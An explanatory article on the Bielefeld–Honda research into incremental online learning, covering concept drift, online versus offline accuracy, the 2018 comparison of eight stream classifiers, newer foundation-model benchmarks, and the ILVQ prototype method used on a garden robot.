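# Barbara Hammer's work with Honda Research Institute Europe on incremental online learning

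## The collaboration and the problem of learning from a stream

In incremental learning, a form of machine learning, a model keeps changing during use, example by example, without going back over all past data. This suits data streams, where examples arrive one after another, possibly for ever. From about 2015 Barbara Hammer, professor of machine learning at Bielefeld University in Germany, worked on such methods with Viktor Losing, a doctoral student, and Heiko Wersing, a chief scientist at Honda Research Institute Europe in Offenbach. They studied classification, in which a program receives a description of something, such as the colours in an image or the speed of a car, and returns one of several labels. The central paper of the collaboration, *Incremental On-line Learning* (Losing, Hammer and Wersing, 2017), compared eight algorithms and appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2018.

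### People, institutions and money

According to Bielefeld University, Hammer earned a doctorate in computer science at Osnabrück in 1999, became a professor at Clausthal in 2004 and moved to Bielefeld in 2010 to lead the Machine Learning group. Wersing earned a doctorate at Bielefeld in 2000 and became an honorary professor there in 2017. His page, *Prof. Dr. Heiko Wersing*, lists papers from 2005 onwards on recognition systems that learn objects online, so Honda had been interested in the subject for about ten years when Losing's first paper appeared.

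The link between the two institutions dates back to at least 2007, when the Offenbach institute signed an agreement with Bielefeld's new Institute for Cognition and Robotics (CoR-Lab), according to Honda's *ASIMO to Assist European Academics in the Pursuit of Intelligence Technologies* (2007). Honda provided two of its ASIMO humanoid robots and supported a graduate school for up to 15 doctoral students and young scientists. Edgar Körner, then president of the Honda institute, said that research on intelligent systems draws on engineering, neurobiology, psychology and linguistics, a range that a single company's research unit rarely covers.

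Losing (2019) thanks Honda's Offenbach institute for funding the doctoral project behind *Memory Models for Incremental Learning Architectures*, names Hammer and Wersing as supervisors, and says most of the work was done at the institute and in Hammer's group. One of the classifiers, Incremental Learning Vector Quantization (ILVQ), draws on research from both sides. It stores labelled points called prototypes and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. Its rule for when to add a prototype comes from earlier work by Wersing and Honda colleagues, and its optional method for learning which features matter in measuring distance comes from papers Hammer co-wrote.

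Lydia Fischer and Jan Philip Göpfert also worked with Hammer and Wersing on related questions. Fischer had affiliations in Offenbach and Bielefeld. In *Certainty-based Prototype Insertion/Deletion for Classification with Metric Adaptation* (2015), Fischer, Hammer and Wersing acknowledge funding from CoR-Lab and Honda for Fischer, and from CITEC, a Bielefeld research centre financed by the German Research Foundation, for Hammer. They also thank Losing for one of their data sets. Göpfert wrote a 2018 paper with Hammer and Wersing on classifiers that decline to answer when data change.

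Losing is first author of all the papers that came out of the thesis project, and Hammer and Wersing are co-authors of each. The main ones are:

- 2015: *Interactive Online Learning for Obstacle Classification on a Mobile Robot*
- 2016: *Choosing the Best Algorithm for an Incremental On-line Learning Task*, and *KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift*, which won a best paper award at a data-mining conference
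- 2017: *Personalized Maneuver Prediction at Intersections*
- 2018: the comparison in *Neurocomputing*, a journal version of the self-adjusting memory, and *Enhancing Very Fast Decision Trees with Local Split-Time Predictions*
- 2019: *Personalized Online Learning of Whole Body Motions Using Multiple Inertial Measurement Units*

The applications (a robot, a car and body-worn motion sensors) are ones a company like Honda would care about, but the algorithms are general, and Losing published source code and links to the data sets.

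### Why a device should learn after it leaves the factory

Most machine learning works in batches. Engineers collect a large data set, fit a model to all of it at once, and ship a model that no longer changes. A manufacturer cannot easily tailor a product to one customer this way, because that customer's data do not exist until the customer starts using the product. Losing gives as examples a learning thermostat, a robotic vacuum cleaner and a lawn mower, each of which has to adapt to one household. There is little data in these cases, so the model has to learn something useful from a few interactions.

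The obvious alternative is to send the new data to a server, retrain the model there from scratch, and send it back. Losing and colleagues accept that this could work, but object that the device would need a permanent connection to keep its model current, which is not always feasible, and that customers may not want to share data about their daily lives. They give no measurements for either drawback, and the importance of each will depend on the product. Losing wrote in 2019 that little was known about commercial use of incremental classifiers and that companies mostly adapted their models by repeated batch training.

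Incremental learning also has drawbacks. A batch algorithm can tune its parameters against the whole data set, whereas an incremental one adjusts them using a few recent examples. The incremental algorithm is therefore often less accurate, its results may depend on the order in which examples arrive, and it is more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as a learning rate) chosen before learning starts. Losing notes some exceptions, such as naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier whose incremental version yields exactly the same model as the batch version, whatever the order of the data.

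### A definition, and three uses of the same words

The formal definition starts from a stream of labelled pairs s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Each pair sᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) consists of an input xᵢ, usually a list of numbers, and its correct label yᵢ. An incremental algorithm turns the stream into a sequence of models h₁, h₂, h₃, ..., where

hᵢ = train(hᵢ₋₁, sᵢ, ..., sᵢ₋ₚ₊₁).

Each model depends only on its predecessor and the last p examples, where p is strictly limited. Older examples can influence the new model only through the previous model. This definition excludes full retraining and, in Losing's reading, the usual way of training a deep neural network, which needs many passes over a stored data set.

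An algorithm that adds a parameter for every example satisfies this definition of incremental learning but will eventually fill any memory. Losing and colleagues therefore reserve the term "online" for incremental algorithms that also have bounded model complexity and running time, so that they can run indefinitely on a device with limited resources. In his thesis, Losing calls these bounded algorithms "lifelong-learning" algorithms and applies "online" to all incremental ones. *Incremental learning algorithms and applications* (2016), an overview by Hammer and Alexander Gepperth of ENSTA ParisTech, defines online learning as updating from one example at a time, and incremental learning as online learning with limited memory. "Incremental" is therefore the narrower term in the overview but the broader one in the later comparison by Losing and colleagues, so readers who move between the papers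 need to check which meaning applies.

"Lifelong" in this sense refers to the learner's use of resources. Losing adds that a lifelong learner must keep learning after it reaches its limits, so it needs a way to compress or discard old information. A learner can stay within these bounds and still give wrong answers, as a heating controller would if it answered "on" every day.

### Keeping, forgetting and changing

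Suppose a thermostat has learned over a winter to turn the heating off at ten in the evening. One night the owner leaves it on until midnight, which may reflect a new habit or just a late visitor. If the thermostat adapts at once, it will ruin a good schedule after every exception, but if it adapts slowly, the owner will have to correct it for weeks after a real change. This conflict is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, because a model needs stability to keep what it has learned and plasticity to pick up new patterns quickly. One common response is to lower the learning rate over time, but Losing observes that such schemes tend to add hyperparameters and work poorly in various cases.

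Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model has too much plasticity and loses what it learned earlier. A photo-sorting program that can tell dogs from cats may fail on dogs after a month of training on nothing but boats, although dogs look just as they did before. Gepperth and Hammer stress that this loss occurs even when the new data do not invalidate the old. They also describe a partial remedy, changing the model only in the region of the input space where the data have changed. Prototype methods suit this approach because moving or adding one stored point does not affect distant ones.

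Sometimes, though, old knowledge becomes outdated because of concept drift. Losing, Wersing and Hammer, in *Memory Models for Incremental Learning Architectures*, a 2018 talk with the same title as the thesis, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), between two moments. The drift is real if P(Y | X) changes, so that the right label for a given input is different. It is virtual if only P(X), the mix of inputs, changes. In a mail filter, real drift occurs when a user tires of a shop's newsletter and the same message goes from wanted to unwanted. Virtual drift occurs when the user books a holiday and many hotel offers arrive, which changes the mix of mail but not the user's judgement of any particular message.

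Real drift is the harder kind for a learner with a long memory, because its stored examples now contradict new ones. The mail filter needs to forget old examples, although forgetting is a fault in the photo program. No fixed rate of forgetting suits both, so the group later built methods specifically for drift.

Along with the dilemma and drift, Gepperth and Hammer describe problems caused by limited memory. Designers can't choose the right model size before seeing the data, so the model has to grow as needed and, once it reaches its maximum size, reassign its existing resources. It must keep past data in a compact form, such as a few summary statistics, a set of prototypes, or a window of recent examples. Hyperparameters that would be tuned once in batch learning may need to change along with the data.

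### Two ways to keep score

An incremental algorithm produces many models, so the question of how accurate it is has more than one answer. Offline accuracy takes the last model only. The algorithm works through a training set in order, and the final model hⱼ then labels a separate test set of k examples:

offline accuracy = (number of test examples where hⱼ(x) = y) / k.

Online accuracy needs no separate test set. Each example serves first as a test of the current model and then as material for the next one:

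online accuracy = (number of i from 1 to t where hᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / t.

In an invented example of the difference, a controller must predict from the outdoor temperature whether a user will want the heating on. Two learners store past days, each labelled with whether the user wanted heating, and copy the label of the stored day with the nearest temperature. Learner A stores each day as soon as it is over, while Learner B waits and stores days three at a time. Each predicts "on" until it has stored something.

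| Day | Temperature | User wants | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 °C | on | on | on |
| 2 | 22 °C | off | on (wrong) | on (wrong) |
| 3 | 19 °C | off | off | on (wrong) |
| 4 | 8 °C | on | on | on |
| 5 | 17 °C | off | off | off |
| 6 | 11 °C | on | on | on |

A's online accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, and B's is 4/6, or 67%. After day 6 both have stored the same six days, so their final models are identical. Let the test set be four new days at 3, 10, 13 and 25 °C, with the user wanting heat on the first three. Both final models get all four right, for an offline accuracy of 100%. The gap between the two scores is 17 percentage points for A and 33 for B, and the difference comes entirely from B's slower start. Losing and colleagues draw the general rule: if two algorithms have equal offline accuracy, the one with the higher online accuracy learned faster on average. (Both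 learners here keep every day they see, so by the 2018 definition they are incremental but not online.)

The rule assumes that examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Real streams often violate this assumption, and a model that has learned nothing can then have high online accuracy. If the same six days are arranged in order of temperature, from 5 to 22 °C, a rule that starts with "on" and then repeats whatever the user wanted the day before makes one mistake, on the first warm day, and scores 5/6. Learner A also scores 5/6 on that ordering. On the test set, the repeating rule stays at "off" and gets only one day in four right. For data without drift, Gepperth and Hammer recommend testing the final model on separate data. Under real drift, where a fixed test set may be out of date, they suggest using the error on the next example and looking at how it changes over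 time as well as its average.

### Where the right answers come from

Every update requires the true label, as does calculating either score. The data set supplies the label in a laboratory, but in a kitchen or a car it has to come from another source, soon enough to be useful, which limits the tasks the method suits. Losing argues that most real tasks tolerate some delay and describes four sources of labels.

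The first is hindsight. A system that predicts whether a driver will turn at a junction can observe the answer once the car is through, without anyone having to supply it. This works for most prediction tasks, and the group's study of commuting drivers relied on it.

A second model can supply labels when later events do not reveal them. A body movement is difficult to recognise while it is under way, but easier once the whole recording is available. A slower classifier therefore labels the completed movement, and the fast classifier that recognises movements in progress learns from that label. Because the slower classifier will sometimes be wrong, Losing requires an incremental algorithm that can cope with faulty training examples.

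The user can also give the label directly, by marking a message as spam or by naming an object for a robot, as in the group's garden experiment. These labels fit the individual user, but providing them takes effort, which is another reason to learn from few examples.

Finally, another sensor or system may be able to provide the correct label some of the time. For example, a camera can find the lanes of a road where there are painted markings, and its output can train a model that estimates lane position from other cues, such as the width of the road and the positions of other vehicles. That model can then take over on a rural road without markings. This arrangement is vulnerable to virtual drift because all the labels come from marked roads, while the device needs the model on unmarked ones, where the inputs may look different and there are no labels to correct it.

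## The 2018 comparison of eight algorithms

Losing and colleagues found little published guidance for engineers choosing an algorithm to learn from a stream of labelled examples. Researchers who propose a new method tend to test it in the settings they built it for, against one or two other methods. Other people often cannot reproduce the results, because the data are proprietary or the paper omits the hyperparameters. Incremental algorithms also lacked a broad comparison like the one Fernández-Delgado and colleagues published for batch learning in 2014. They tested 179 batch classifiers on 121 data sets, and random forests came first, closely followed by support vector machines.

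The group first tried to fill this gap with a six-page conference paper, *Choosing the Best Algorithm for an Incremental On-line Learning Task* (Losing, Hammer and Wersing, 2016), which compared seven methods on ten data sets and measured only the accuracy of the final model. The 2018 review added an eighth method, a far larger data set, a test of tuning on few examples, and a measure of online accuracy. It also included a brief trial on drifting data, which belongs with the group's later work on drift.

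### How the methods update

Two of the eight methods are versions of the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with the widest possible margin and stores only the training examples that fix the boundary, called support vectors. The incremental SVM (ISVM) also keeps a limited number of "candidate vectors", recent examples that may become support vectors later, and updates the exact solution as each new example arrives. LASVM considers only the current example. It checks whether that example should become a support vector, then removes any stored vectors that are no longer needed. Its solution is approximate, but it trains much faster.

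Two methods use decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of tests on single features. An online random forest has a fixed number of trees that vote on the label. Once a leaf has collected enough examples, the algorithm tries several random splits and keeps the one that best separates the labels. Learn++ collects a chunk of examples, trains a group of new trees on it, and adds them to a weighted vote. It does not revise its old trees, so it combines what it learned from different chunks only through the voting weights.

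The incremental extreme learning machine (IELM) is a neural network with fixed random input weights. It learns only its output weights, using a least-squares calculation that it can update one example or one chunk at a time. The designer must choose the number of hidden neurons in advance, and the network needs at least that many examples before it can start.

Linear stochastic gradient descent (SGD) scores each class with a weighted sum of the features and corrects the weights w after each example:

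wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − λ∇L(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

Here λ is the learning rate, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which measures how far the prediction ŷᵢ was from the true label yᵢ. The review uses the hinge loss, so an example that is already on the correct side of the decision boundary by a safe margin does not change the model.

Gaussian naive Bayes keeps a mean and a variance for every feature in every class. It treats the features as independent and picks the class that makes the new input most probable. It has no hyperparameters to tune, but it describes each class as a single cluster, which is a poor fit for a class such as a digit that people write in two ways.

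ILVQ, the prototype method, adds prototypes in response to errors and places them by a rule that the group developed for its garden robot.

### Eleven data sets and three settings

The review uses 11 public data sets with between 2 and 5,000 features and between 2 and 100 classes. The sets include handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), spoken letters (Isolet), photographs of objects (COIL and Outdoor) and simulated particle collisions (SUSY). The smallest training set has 1,400 examples and the largest, SUSY, has 4.5 million. Each algorithm went through the training data once, in the same shuffled order, and the published figures are averages over ten repetitions. Losing and colleagues stopped any run that took more than 24 hours.

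They ran the comparison in three settings:

- Full tuning: an automatic search chose the hyperparameters using the whole training set, and the final model then labelled a separate test set.
- Small-sample tuning: the search used only 20% of the training set, and never more than 1,000 examples. The test was otherwise the same.
- Online: the hyperparameters came from small-sample tuning, and the score was online accuracy on the remaining training examples.

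Full tuning shows the best a method can do, but a real device could not use it, because someone has to choose the settings before the data exist. For SUSY, the 1,000-example tuning limit is about 0.02% of the training data.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the average number of parameters in the final model.

| Method | Data sets finished | Offline, full tuning | Offline, small-sample tuning | Online | Parameters, full tuning | Parameters, small-sample tuning |
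|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISVM | 9 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 89.9 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million |
| LASVM | 10 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 2.5 million | 2.9 million |
| Online random forest | 11 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 75.6 | 54,000 | 226,000 |
| ILVQ | 11 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 64,000 | 216,000 |
| Learn++ | 10 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 77.4 | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| IELM | 10 | 86.5 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 344,000 | 151,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 11 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 7,300 | 7,300 |
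| Linear SGD | 11 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 61.4 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

### Accuracy and size

The SVMs have the highest average accuracy in every setting and by far the largest models. The number of support vectors grows with the number of examples, especially where classes overlap, and a task with many classes needs several two-class SVMs. On Overlap, an artificial data set with two features, ISVM reached 82.2% with about 10,000 parameters, while ILVQ reached 83.0% with 235. ISVM could not finish MNIST, which has 60,000 training examples, within 24 hours, and neither SVM finished SUSY. Learn++ and IELM also failed on SUSY, which Losing attributes to inefficient MATLAB code rather than the algorithms.

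Losing and colleagues recommend ILVQ as an accurate and compact alternative to the SVMs. Its average size is close to that of the forest, but their relative sizes vary widely between data sets. Each ILVQ prototype stores one number per feature, so prototypes are small when the data has few features. On Letter, a set of printed capitals with 16 features, ILVQ needed 14,000 parameters and the forest 168,000. On Gisette, which has 5,000 features, ILVQ needed 263,000 and the forest only 4,700, because a tree stores only the features it tests.

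The low average for linear SGD is also misleading, because its accuracy varied widely between datasets. With small-sample tuning, it scored 95.4% on Gisette, behind only the two SVMs, but 12.1% on COIL, which has 100 classes and 18 training examples per class. The review therefore recommends linear models for large tasks with many features and advises against them for tasks with few features or few examples per class.

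### Why trees start slowly

With small-sample tuning, the forest and ILVQ have similar offline accuracy, at 86.9% and 87.7%. Online, the forest falls to 75.6% and ILVQ only to 86.3%.

Losing and colleagues attribute the gap to how trees grow. A tree adds a split only when the examples seen so far require one, and one or two features are usually enough to tell a handful of examples apart. Early on, the tree therefore leaves most of the available information unused, until further examples force more splits. A prototype method compares a new input with its stored points on every feature from the start. On Isolet, which has 617 features, the forest ended up more accurate than ILVQ (92.0% against 89.4%) but was much less accurate online (69.2% against 84.7%).

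A slow start affects online accuracy less as the stream gets longer. On SUSY, with millions of examples, the forest's offline and online accuracy were both 79.3%. The choice between trees and prototypes therefore depends on how many examples a device will receive and whether its early mistakes matter. An online forest is a poor choice for a household product that has to become useful after a few corrections, even if the forest would eventually perform better.

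### Do the averages hold up?

Each average covers only the data sets that the method finished. This could favour the SVMs, which did not finish SUSY. No method scored above 80% on that data set, and it pulls down the averages of the forest and ILVQ. The review addresses this with a second ranking that places a method last wherever it did not finish. Another check is to average only the nine data sets that ISVM finished. With full tuning, this gives about 92.3% for ISVM, 89.7% for the forest and 89.3% for ILVQ. The order of these three does not change, and ISVM still leads by about three percentage points. LASVM drops to 91.8% on these nine, so its tiny lead over ISVM in the table comes from its very good result on MNIST, which ISVM did not finish.

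The Outdoor data cause a different problem for the online averages. Online accuracy should normally be a little below offline accuracy because it includes early mistakes. But on Outdoor, ILVQ scored 63.2% offline and 82.6% online, and ISVM scored 71.9% and 86.4%. Losing and colleagues conclude that the training and test images differ. The robot photographed its objects in changing outdoor light, which alters the colours that the classifier relies on. In a shuffled stream, the classifier has probably already learned a similar image taken in the same light. The offline score is therefore a better guide to how a robot would cope with unfamiliar light.

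Without this one data set, ILVQ's average falls from 90.1% offline to 86.6% online, a loss of 3.6 points instead of 1.4, while the forest's average falls from 89.8% to 79.8%, a loss of 10.0 points instead of 11.3. The forest still starts more slowly, but the contrast is smaller than in the published averages.

### Tuning on a small sample

For most methods, tuning on a small sample reduced accuracy only slightly. The average drop was 0.3 points or less for the SVMs and Learn++, and 1.2 points for ILVQ. Losing and colleagues conclude that a few examples are usually enough to choose hyperparameters.

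There were exceptions. IELM lost 3.1 points because a network with few hidden neurons was good enough for the tuning sample but too small for the full task. ILVQ's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 73.4% on SUSY. The forest's average loss of 2.3 points came mostly from Outdoor, where its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 57.6%.

The effect on model size was larger. The average forest grew about fourfold and the average ILVQ model more than threefold. When the tuning sample is small, the search tends to select settings that make a model grow quickly, and the model keeps growing after this has stopped being useful. Losing and colleagues suggest adjusting the growth rate during learning, for example according to current accuracy, but they did not test this. On a device with little memory, a model four times as large could be a worse problem than losing a point or two of accuracy.

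The algorithms also differ in how much tuning they need. Naive Bayes needs none and tree methods need little, but the SVMs and ILVQ have several settings that depend on the data set, so ILVQ's good results take more work to achieve.

### Which methods can run without end?

The review's concluding table rates each method on properties such as accuracy, speed and ease of tuning. The most important property is whether a method suits endless learning. IELM, linear SGD and naive Bayes are suitable because their size never changes, but they are also the three least accurate methods when fully tuned. The SVMs and the forest are unsuitable because their models keep growing and, according to Losing and colleagues, can't be limited in a straightforward way. The 2016 paper contains the same conclusion.

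ILVQ and Learn++ fall between these groups. Both grow, but a designer can cap their size by deleting ILVQ's worst prototype or Learn++'s worst classifier. ILVQ is attractive for a device that has to learn for years because it can be capped and is nearly as accurate as the forest offline and much better online. However, the review did not run ILVQ with a cap, so the comparison does not show how much accuracy it would lose under a strict limit.

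The case against the two SVMs is stronger than the case against the forest. Methods for reducing the number of support vectors existed, but Losing and colleagues knew of no practical one that guaranteed a maximum number. They say only that the forest would need a depth limit or pruning at some point. Such a limit might be acceptable in many applications, but the review does not test this.

### Limits of the comparison

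The reviewers have an interest in the result, because ILVQ uses their own placement rule and they recorded the Outdoor images. However, they rank the SVMs above ILVQ for accuracy, gave every method that needed tuning the same automatic search, and published links to all the code and data. With full tuning, ILVQ also did worse than five of the other methods on the group's own Outdoor data.

The comparison includes no deep neural networks. Its only neural network is IELM, whose hidden layer is not trained. Most of the image data consisted of simple colour or shape measurements, or raw pixels, so it is unclear from the review how the rankings would change with features from a modern vision network.

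The main experiments assume that the data are stationary, so all examples come from one unchanging distribution. Shuffling enforces this within each training set, but a real stream arrives in time order, and its early examples may not resemble later ones. In the online setting, the algorithm also receives each label immediately. These assumptions make it easier to see why one algorithm learns faster than another, but they leave out changing data and delayed labels, two of the main difficulties for a device in daily use.

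Losing and colleagues chose methods to represent families of algorithms, and they expected their conclusions to apply to later variants. Newer comparisons partly test this expectation.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The biggest change since the review is the arrival of tabular foundation models. These are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. The user supplies labelled examples along with a new input, and the model returns a label in one step, without changing its weights. On a data stream, its predictions adapt as the stored examples change. Lourenço, Gama and Xing report in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) that one such model with a simple sliding memory outperformed ensembles of incremental trees on every changing data stream they tested.

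Later tests agree. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, limited the memory to 1,000 examples and still beat six established stream learners on all seven of their streams, by between 0.45 and 19.59 percentage points. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, compared these models with tree ensembles and other methods on nine streams, and also measured running time:

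| Method | Mean online accuracy | Time per example | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM, a foundation model with 1.64 billion parameters | 86.9% | 167 ms | graphics processor |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 79.1% | 6.3 ms | ordinary processor |
| SAM-kNN, the Bielefeld–Honda self-adjusting memory | 75.5% | 0.45 ms | ordinary processor |

These results remove one part of the 2018 trade-off, because the most accurate method can now also run indefinitely. A foundation model with a fixed memory has a constant size, and each new memory depends only on the old one and the latest example, so it meets the review's definition of online learning. But accuracy is now more strongly tied to computing time and model size. TabFM takes about 370 times as long per example as SAM-kNN, even with better hardware, and has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the average ISVM, which may be fine for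 a server but not for a lawn mower.

Verma and colleagues also found that tree ensembles took longer to reach their initial level, because their split tests require enough examples. SAM-kNN and the foundation models, which work from stored examples, started quickly. Over whole streams of 18,000 examples or more, though, Adaptive Random Forest was more accurate on average than SAM-kNN. The forest's poor online average in the 2018 review therefore reflects short streams and an older algorithm, and should not be generalised to all tree ensembles. Working from stored examples also has a weakness. In one of the new experiments, irrelevant features distorted the distances that a nearest-neighbour method relies on.

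Other researchers question the rule that a stream learner may not keep its past data. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) tested ordinary random forests on 11 real streams. They retrained one of the forests every 50 examples on all the data seen so far. Batch methods often did better than stream learners designed to detect change. In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) call the storage restriction somewhat arbitrary, since memory and computing power are much less scarce than when the field began. Their method, which retrains a tree on stored data and filters out old examples that no longer fit, was among the best on 24 streams.

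The review's figures partly support this argument. The COIL training set has 1,800 examples with 21 features each, or 37,800 numbers. ISVM's model of it had 58,000 parameters with full tuning and 180,000 with small-sample tuning, so storing every example would have taken less space than storing the model. For small tasks like this, the case for incremental learning has to rest on the time and energy it saves by avoiding retraining, not on memory. The case is stronger for an endless stream, which eventually fills any store.

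Neither Lee and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues tested incremental SVMs or ILVQ, so their results do not show whether the 2018 ranking of those methods would hold on newer data. The review is out of date as a guide to the most accurate stream classifier available, but it remains useful for choosing among small models that learn on modest hardware, particularly when there are few examples.

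## Learning from one user: a garden robot and commuting drivers

ILVQ, the prototype method in the 2018 comparison, began as the classifier for a robot that learns to recognise objects on a lawn. The group later applied the same idea, a model that learns from one user, to the daily drives of eleven commuters. In both projects the data come in groups of similar examples, such as ten pictures of one ball or forty readings from one approach to a junction. This grouping can make a classifier look much better than it is, so how the group split its data for testing matters as much as the choice of algorithm.

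### A robot that asks for names

*Interactive online learning for obstacle classification on a mobile robot* (Losing, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) describes a wheeled robot with a PlayStation camera pointed at the ground and a laptop on top. It drives at random across the grass. A program compares the camera picture with a continually updated colour model of the lawn and treats anything clearly different as an obstacle. The robot then stops in front of it. The user watches the pictures on an iPad and can label the object, and the classifier learns the label at once. New objects can appear at any time.

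If the user gives no label, the robot announces its own answer, or reports that the object is unknown or that its answer is uncertain. Each known object can have its own action, such as a spoken comment, driving around it or driving over it. The robot carries out these actions only when its confidence is high, and otherwise avoids the object. This is a sensible default, because a needless detour around a leaf does little harm. The robot also treats the border of the garden as an object to avoid, which keeps it on the grass. But if the classifier mistakes a flower bed for a leaf with high confidence, the robot may drive over it.

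Honda had a product in mind for this kind of teaching. The Offenbach institute's patent *Trainable autonomous lawn mower* (Einecke, Franzius and Wersing, 2015) describes a mower that learns typical obstacles from its owner. In the simplest case, the owner puts the mower in front of an obstacle and switches on the learning function.

### ILVQ step by step

Losing describes the algorithm as follows:

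1. The model starts with no prototypes.
2. When the first example of a class arrives, ILVQ stores it as a prototype of that class.
3. For every other example, ILVQ finds the nearest prototype with the right label and the nearest one with a wrong label. It moves the first towards the example and the second away from it.
4. It saves the example and its two distances in a short-term memory, which holds the latest 200 examples.
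5. If the model gave the wrong label, an error counter goes up by one. When the counter reaches a preset threshold, ILVQ adds a prototype and sets the counter back to zero.

The model therefore grows quickly while it makes many mistakes and slowly once it makes few. Each prototype also has its own learning rate, which falls over time, so old prototypes settle while new ones can still move. This is how the method addresses the stability-plasticity dilemma.

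The moves in step 3 reduce a cost that Sato and Yamada introduced in 1995. For each example, the cost depends on the term

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with the right label and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. The term lies between −1 and 1. It is negative if the model labels the example correctly, and close to −1 if the example is far nearer to the right prototype than to any wrong one. The full cost J passes each term through an increasing function, such as a logistic curve, and adds up the results. Each update shifts the two prototypes slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

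w± := w± − λ ∂J/∂w±,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positions of the two prototypes and λ is the learning rate.

In an invented example, each object has a single colour value from 0 to 20, and the model has a "shoe" prototype at 4 and a "ball" prototype at 10. A ball at 12 is 2 units from the right prototype and 8 from the wrong one, so the squared distances are d⁺ = 4 and d⁻ = 64, and the term is −60/68, or −0.88. A shoe at 11 is 7 units from the right prototype and 1 from the wrong one, so the term is (49 − 1)/(49 + 1), or +0.96, and the model misclassifies it as a ball.

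### Where to put a new prototype

Step 5 does not specify where the new prototype should go. Earlier methods used rules of thumb. One, from Honda's work in 2005, picks the misclassified example closest to a prototype of another class. The group's replacement, COSMOS (short for "cost minimization sampling"), randomly samples examples from the short-term memory. It tries each one as an extra prototype, recalculates the cost over the whole memory, and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

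Suppose the memory in the invented case holds two balls and three shoes. The table shows the cost term for each object, before any change and after adding either of two possible new prototypes. For simplicity, it sums the terms without applying the logistic curve.

| Recent example | No new prototype | New shoe prototype at 11 | New shoe prototype at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at 12 | −0.88 | +0.60 | −0.80 |
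| Ball at 13 | −0.80 | +0.38 | −0.47 |
| Shoe at 11 | +0.96 | −1.00 | +0.96 |
| Shoe at 17 | +0.55 | −0.15 | −0.96 |
| Shoe at 18 | +0.51 | −0.13 | −1.00 |
| Total | +0.34 | −0.30 | −2.27 |

The older rule would choose the shoe at 11, because it is the mistake closest to the ball prototype. That corrects all three shoes but causes both balls to be misclassified. COSMOS would choose the shoe at 18, which beats the other four candidates. That corrects two shoes and keeps both balls right, leaving one error on a shoe that looks like a ball.

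Losing found the same pattern on Overlap, the artificial data set with partly overlapping classes. The older rule ended with 34.2% test error and about 30 prototypes, whereas COSMOS ended with 21.3% error and 21 prototypes. A single stray example can cause the older rule to repeatedly add prototypes in the same spot. Two other rules, which place a prototype at the centre of a group of misclassified examples, had errors of 25% to 26%.

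The search takes little computation because the memory and the sample both have a fixed size. To save more time, ILVQ recalculates the stored distances only when it adds a prototype, not each time one moves. Losing reports that this shortcut had little or no effect on accuracy. A bigger weakness is that overlapping classes always produce errors, so the counter keeps triggering new prototypes. Losing suggests deleting prototypes by the same cost criterion but did not implement this. A related 2015 method by Fischer and colleagues inserts and deletes prototypes based on how certain the classifier is.

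The name ILVQ refers to more than one algorithm. Kirstein, Wersing and Koerner (2008) used it for the long-term memory of an earlier system that a person could teach interactively. *Decentralised and collaborative machine learning framework for IoT* (2023) uses a different ILVQ, by Xu and colleagues, which adds a prototype when an example differs enough from those already stored.

### Shuffled pictures and whole approaches

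To test the robot's classifier, the group recorded the Outdoor data, which contain 4,000 pictures of 40 objects. They recorded ten approaches to each object under varying light, with ten pictures per approach. A histogram of 21 numbers describes the colours in each picture.

In use, the robot has to recognise objects during approaches that were not in the training data. To test this realistically, Losing trained ILVQ on pictures from seven approaches per object and tested it on pictures from other approaches. For comparison, Losing also shuffled all the pictures and trained ILVQ on a random 60% of them.

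| Rule for placing prototypes | Test error, whole approaches held out | Test error, pictures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | 38.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistake nearest to another class | 40.4% | 22.0% |
| Centre of the largest cluster of mistakes | 40.8% | 21.5% |
| Average of mistakes around the worst prototype | 41.2% | 18.8% |

Shuffling cuts the error of COSMOS by more than half, although the classifier itself is no better. It has already trained on a near-copy of almost every test picture, which also explains ILVQ's high online score on these data in 2018. If each picture has a 60% chance of being in the training set, the chance that none of the ten pictures from an approach is in it is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

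The error on the training pictures was 9.0% when whole approaches were held out and 14.1% when the pictures were shuffled, so a developer who looked only at this figure would wrongly expect the robot to do better on new approaches than on shuffled pictures.

COSMOS is the best rule in both tests, but it leads by only about two percentage points when whole approaches are held out. Losing explains that each class has few examples and that these form tight clusters, so there are few good or bad places to choose from. The colour features are a much larger problem, because a better placement rule cannot restore information they have lost. They record the mix of colours in a picture, and direct sunlight makes many different objects look yellower. According to Losing, two objects in the same light often have more similar features than one object in two different lights.

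Losing therefore proposes features from a deep neural network, which the learning method could use without any other change. Other researchers have combined incremental learning with such features. *Incremental online learning of objects for robots operating in real environments* joins a convolutional network, a neural network for images, to a second network that grows as it learns. The robot in *Tell me what this is* (2020) also learns new objects from a person, and its method is close to the prototype idea. A fixed program turns each picture into a list of features. If the list is close enough to a stored point of the same class, the system averages it into that point; otherwise it stores the list as a new point. ILVQ, by contrast, adds points when it makes mistakes.

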